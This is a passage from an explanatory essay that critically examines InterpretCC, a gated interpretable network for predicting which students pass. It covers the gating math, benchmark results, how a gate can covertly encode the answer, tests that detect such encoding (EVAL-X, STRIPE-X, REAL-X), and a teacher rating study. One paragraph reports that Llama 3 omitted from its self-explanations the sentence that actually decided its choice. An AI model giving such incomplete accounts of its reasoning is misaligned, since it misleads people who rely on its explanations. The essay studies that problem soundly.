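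wᵢ = exp((sᵢ + gᵢ)/τ) / Σⱼ exp((sⱼ + gⱼ)/τ)

When the temperature τ is close to zero, nearly all the weight goes to one group, while a high temperature spreads it out. The noise leads the network to use groups that the gate currently ranks lower, as sampling layouts did in *Learning to Reason*, but without the policy gradient. In feature gating, each feature has an independent gate, so any number of gates can open.

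During training, the masks are soft, so every expert runs and learns from every case. In use, the system closes every group whose weight doesn't exceed a threshold. With invented scores for one student and a temperature of 1, this might look as follows:

| | Effort | Regularity | Proactivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gate score | 2.0 | 1.2 | −0.5 |
| Noise in one training step | 0.1 | 1.3 | −0.4 |
| Weight in that step | 0.39 | 0.59 | 0.02 |
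| Weight without noise | 0.65 | 0.29 | 0.05 |
| Weight in use, threshold 0.1 | 0.65 | 0.29 | 0 |
| Expert's score for passing | −1.5 | 0.5 | 2.0 |

The final score is 0.65 · (−1.5) + 0.29 · 0.5 ≈ −0.83. With the proactivity expert included it would be −0.73, so closing that group changes the score slightly. Because the weights sum to one, a threshold of 0.5 or more leaves at most one group open.

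### Results on eight datasets

Swamy and colleagues tested InterpretCC on data from four online courses, a breast cancer dataset, two collections of texts and a synthetic dataset. For the courses, the networks predicted whether a student would pass, using 45 features of the student's clicks in the first 40% of the course, such as the number of pauses in videos. The table gives accuracy in percent (balanced accuracy for the courses), with the standard deviation over three training runs.

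| Dataset | Undivided network | Feature gating | Group routing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer | 89.70 ± 1.05 | 78.19 ± 3.54 | 94.85 ± 1.25 |
| Digital signal processing course | 82.81 ± 2.61 | 90.75 ± 0.01 | 84.90 ± 7.59 |
| Geomatics course | 72.96 ± 1.59 | 71.92 ± 0.01 | 81.58 ± 0.57 |
| Water treatment course | 73.93 ± 3.76 | 82.89 ± 0.04 | 78.34 ± 0.95 |
| African cities course | 74.90 ± 5.28 | 77.80 ± 0.01 | 72.08 ± 3.71 |
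| News topics | 89.93 ± 3.32 | 85.72 ± 5.31 | 90.35 ± 1.07 |
| Film reviews | 91.12 ± 2.03 | 88.21 ± 3.41 | 91.75 ± 1.86 |
| Synthetic | 86.67 ± 0.31 | 89.51 ± 0.51 | 89.47 ± 2.89 |

The gain on breast cancer was measured on a small test set, a tenth of the dataset's 569 patients, so five percentage points correspond to about three patients. Feature gating lost more than 11 points on the same data, although it used about 40% of the features on average. Swamy and colleagues suggest that this diagnosis needs more features.

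The tiny deviations for feature gating on the courses are hard to believe. The geomatics course had 452 students, so about 45 were in the test set, and changing one prediction would move balanced accuracy by at least two points. Either the three runs agreed almost perfectly, or the deviations are written as fractions, so 0.01 means one percentage point.

Swamy and colleagues report that InterpretCC matched or beat the undivided network in 15 of 16 comparisons, counting overlapping 95% intervals as a match. Such overlap is easy to get with three runs, but the results still show no sign that dividing the features into groups reduces accuracy much.

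### Other groups, other explanations

For the courses, the researchers tried three ways of grouping the features. The first grouped them by the research paper that had proposed them. The second used patterns of learning from educational research, such as effort, consistency and proactivity. For the third, the researchers asked GPT-4 to group the features as an expert on learning would.

No grouping was best on every course. On the geomatics course, grouping by paper reached 69.6%, while patterns reached 81.6% and GPT-4's groups 81.2%. On the water treatment course, grouping by paper was best with 78.3%, and patterns were worst with 72.3%. The main table shows only the best of the three for each course, which makes group routing look better than it would with one grouping used throughout. Averaged over the four courses, grouping by paper scored 75.6%, patterns 77.6% and GPT-4's groups 78.1%,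 compared with 76.7% for the undivided network.

The choice of groups also changes the explanations. On the signal processing course, the network with GPT-4's groups relied most often on "competency", followed by interaction patterns and assessment. When the groups were based on patterns instead, the network gave effort, proactivity, consistency and control each more than half the weight when they were open. A student could therefore get one explanation that cites competency and another, from a network trained on the same data, that cites proactivity. Both could be accurate because they describe different networks, but each is limited to the groups defined for its network.

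The names also depend on whoever defined the groups. For the news texts, the system sorted words into the ten main Dewey Decimal classes, which libraries use to arrange books. It opened the "Language" class most often. Swamy and colleagues suspect that this class collected words that didn't fit elsewhere, so readers would learn little about those words from its name.

InterpretCC describes the 30 features in the breast cancer dataset as ten measurements on each of three cell nuclei, and groups them by nucleus. According to the dataset's documentation, the features are the average, standard error and largest values of ten measurements across all the nuclei in an image. If the documentation is right, an explanation that names "cell 3" refers to a cell that doesn't exist, even if the network computes exactly what the layout shows.

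### A test with known explanations

The synthetic dataset has 5,000 points in five clusters. In each cluster, a known subset of the 20 features determines the label. Swamy and colleagues compared several networks' explanations with these features. On one measure of agreement, feature gating scored 94.8% (± 4.1) and group routing 89.5% (± 0.6), while three post-hoc methods applied to an undivided network scored between 83.5% and 87.3%. The ranking changed on a measure of whether an explanation lists the right top five features, where the best post-hoc method scored 92% (± 16) and group routing 76% (± 23).

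This test compares explanations with the data, not with the network, so a network that learned to rely on the wrong features would score badly even if its explanation accurately showed which features it used. The paper lists every interpretable design as "always 100" for faithfulness to the network itself, but that figure follows from how the designs are supposed to work, not from a measurement.

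### How a closed group can decide the outcome

Suppose there are two groups, quizzes and videos, and only quiz results determine who passes. The gate reads both groups and could learn this rule:

| Quiz results | Videos watched | Group the gate opens | Expert's output |
|---|---|---|---|
| good | many | videos | pass |
| good | few | videos | pass |
| poor | many | quizzes | fail |
| poor | few | quizzes | fail |

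A student with good quiz results gets the explanation that the network used only video watching. But the videos expert outputs "pass" however many videos the student watched. If the quiz results had been poor, the gate would have opened the other group and the network would have predicted "fail". The quiz results therefore decided the prediction by determining which group the gate opened, even though their own group stayed closed, and the number of videos watched had no effect.

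Training doesn't rule this out. A gate that opened quizzes for everyone would give the same predictions with the same number of open groups, so neither the right answers nor a penalty on open groups favours that gate. The same freedom let the find module do the filter module's work in the audit of module outputs.

The gate can also convey the answer through its weight, which multiplies the expert's output, without changing which group it opens. Suppose it opens only the videos group for every student, with a weight of 0.9 for those with good quiz results and 0.6 for the rest, and the expert always outputs a pass probability of 0.67. The results are 0.60 and 0.40, on either side of the usual cut-off of 0.5, so quiz results decide which students are predicted to pass even though the list of open groups is the same for everyone.

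Puli, Nguyen and Ranganath (2024), in *Explanations that reveal all through the definition of encoding*, define the problem precisely for explanations that select part of the input. Let *v* be the selected features, *a* their values, and *E*ᵥ = 1 the event that the explanation selects *v*. The explanation encodes the answer *y* if, for some of the selections it makes, knowing that *v* was the selection helps to predict *y* even when the values are already known. For such selections, typically

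q(y | xᵥ = a, Eᵥ = 1) ≠ q(y | xᵥ = a)

where *q* is the probability. In the example, let half the students have good quiz results, whatever they watch. Someone who knows only that a student watched many videos should give a pass a probability of 0.5. Someone who also knows that the gate opened "videos" should give it a probability of 1.

### Encoding in trained networks

Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues (2021) showed in *Have We Learned to Explain?* that networks do learn such codes. They studied systems with the same basic structure as InterpretCC, in which a selector picks features for each case and a jointly trained predictor receives only those features. One of these systems, L2X, recognised handwritten digits with 96.0% accuracy from a single pixel. The pixel's position can reveal the digit even though its brightness can't, if the selector first recognises the digit and then picks a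 position that the predictor has learned to associate with it.

Jethani and colleagues also proved that if the features fully determine the answer and there are at least as many features as there are possible answers, the best solution under a penalty on selected features never needs to select more than one feature. With six groups, a gate has 64 possible combinations of open and closed groups, many more than the two needed to encode "pass" or "fail".

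A less extreme case arises when a hidden feature determines which other features matter. Jethani and colleagues give the example of patients with chest pain. If troponin, a blood marker of heart damage, is abnormal, images of the heart help predict the risk of death, but if it is normal, a chest X-ray may be more useful. A selector can use the troponin level to choose the right image and leave troponin out of the explanation. The predictor then uses the image, but the doctor doesn't learn why that image mattered.

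Puli and colleagues found this pattern in explanations by Llama 3, a language model from Meta. The model was given short reviews with one adjective describing the reviewer's day, another describing the film, and a closing sentence that sometimes said to swap the two. The instructions were to list every word its selection depended on. In more than 70% of cases, the model picked the right adjective but left out the sentence that determined which one was right.

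### Tests that could detect a code

The simplest test is to hide the features and try to predict the network's decision from the selection alone. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution*, did this for networks that classify a text from words they have highlighted. On film reviews, the positions of the highlights predicted one network's decisions 69.1% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. For another system, which trains its selector and predictor separately, the figure was 54.2%. They point out that such a result doesn't prove that the predictor uses the information in the selection. For example, a gate might select the "effort" group more often for failing students simply because effort is what matters for them.

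For InterpretCC, this test would need only the list of open groups for each student. A second version could add the groups' weights. Swamy and colleagues cite Jacovi and Goldberg's paper and accept that their explanations could mislead, but the main text of their paper reports no such test.

Jethani and colleagues propose a different check, EVAL-X. It trains a separate model on random selections of features, so it learns to predict from the features' values but can't learn the selector's code. When given only the single pixel that L2X selected from each image, EVAL-X recognised just 11.4% of the digits, barely better than the 10% expected from guessing.

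EVAL-X can still rate an encoding explanation above an honest one. Puli and colleagues therefore subtract a penalty, in a score they call STRIPE-X:

STRIPE-X = EVAL-X − α · φ

Here EVAL-X is the average logarithm of the right answer's probability given the values shown, and φ is the average amount of information that the choice of features adds about the answer once those values are known. For the quiz example, with the value of α = 20 that Puli and colleagues used, the scores would be:

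| Gate | EVAL-X | φ | STRIPE-X |
|---|---|---|---|
| always opens quizzes | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| always opens videos | −0.69 | 0 | −0.69 |
| follows the rule in the table above | −0.35 | 0.35 | −7.28 |

EVAL-X ranks the encoding gate above the one that always opens videos, because half of the encoding gate's explanations show informative quiz results. STRIPE-X ranks the encoding gate last. Puli and colleagues prove that with a large enough α, STRIPE-X scores every encoding explanation below every non-encoding one. The proof assumes exact probabilities, but in practice other models have to estimate them, and the estimates can be wrong.

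They also prove that the retraining benchmark of Hooker and colleagues can give an encoding explanation the best possible score. Even EVAL-X can be manipulated. *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks* (2023) describes explanations of film reviews built to encode the label. With only ten selected words, these explanations reached an EVAL-X accuracy of 83.7%.

### Remedies, and what the design still guarantees

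Jethani and colleagues' remedy, REAL-X, trains the predictor on random selections and trains the selector to work with that predictor. On the digits, REAL-X was 93.8% accurate, and EVAL-X still reached 86.7% accuracy from the pixels REAL-X selected. In a test on chest X-rays, two radiologists ranked its selections best of four methods, with an average rank of 1.08.

InterpretCC could adopt this by training each expert on its own group for all students, whether or not the gate opens that group. The videos expert would then learn that videos don't predict passing, and could no longer predict success just because its group is open. The weights would also need to change, for example by giving all open groups equal weight.

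This doesn't solve the troponin problem. Puli and colleagues tested REAL-X on images with four patches, where the colour of one patch determined which of two animal pictures gave the label. When limited to one patch, REAL-X always chose the relevant animal and left out the colour patch. They show that a non-encoding explanation must include every informative input used to choose it.

A gate could meet this condition by opening the same group first for everyone, then using only the groups already open to choose the next one, much as the questionnaire behind MoDN uses earlier answers to pick the next question. Everything that influenced the choice would then be visible. This would probably require opening more groups per case and might reduce accuracy. Opening the same groups for everyone, with fixed weights, would also meet the condition, but the layout would no longer be dynamic.

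The 2025 paper no longer uses the phrase "because and only because". Its new example lists two aspects of a student's behaviour, followed by the claim that the model "did not use any other aspects". This claim is still too strong because the gate used all of them. Swamy and colleagues acknowledge that the gate is a black box and defend this as a deliberate choice. They think users want to know which features the prediction used, and that explaining why the gate selected them wouldn't help anyone act.

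But a student who wants to know what to change needs to know what the gate's output depends on. If the gate always opens the video features and conveys the quiz results through the weight it gives them, the explanation would lead a failing student to watch more videos, which would have no effect on the prediction. Similarly, a bank using this design couldn't truthfully tell an applicant that a closed group of features had played no part in a refusal, because the gate may have used them. The bank could check by replacing the closed features with another applicant's and running the whole network again, including the gate.

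The design does offer a narrower guarantee that an undivided network lacks. In use, the experts receive only the open groups, so if the gate's weights stay fixed, changing a closed feature can't alter the output. This rules out a hidden path through the experts and limits where an error in the final calculation can come from.

### What 56 teachers thought of the explanations

Swamy and colleagues recruited 56 teachers through Prolific, an online service for finding study participants. The teachers saw predictions for four students on the signal processing course, with explanations from four networks. Besides the two versions of InterpretCC, these were NAM, which adds up a separate score for each feature, and SENN, which forms its own unnamed concepts. The teachers rated each explanation from 1 to 5:

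| Criterion | Feature gating | Group routing | SENN | NAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usefulness | 3.88 | 3.53 | 3.30 | 3.25 |
| Trustworthiness | 3.78 | 3.36 | 3.64 | 3.28 |
| Actionability | 3.77 | 3.37 | 3.25 | 3.08 |
| Completeness | 3.67 | 3.10 | 3.76 | 3.18 |
| Conciseness | 3.68 | 3.72 | 2.82 | 3.13 |
| Overall (standard deviation) | 3.78 (0.77) | 3.41 (0.88) | 3.38 (0.85) | 3.20 (0.81) |

Feature gating did best overall. Group routing, the version with named groups, was barely ahead of SENN and got the lowest rating for completeness. The displays differed a lot. In one example, the group routing display showed one curve for one group, while SENN's covered 180 values for each of five concepts. Swamy and colleagues acknowledge that how they presented the explanations may have influenced the ratings.

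The study measured plausibility. The teachers weren't told whether the predictions were right, so their ratings can't show whether the explanations would help them notice a wrong prediction. They also had no reason to doubt the explanations' central claim, because the text beside the feature-gating graphs said the model "only used these features to make the prediction".

Group routing predicted that one student would fail, and according to the text, the model had used only "proactivity". It would have been more accurate to say that the network took all 45 features as input, selected proactivity without showing why, and calculated its prediction from the two features in that group.
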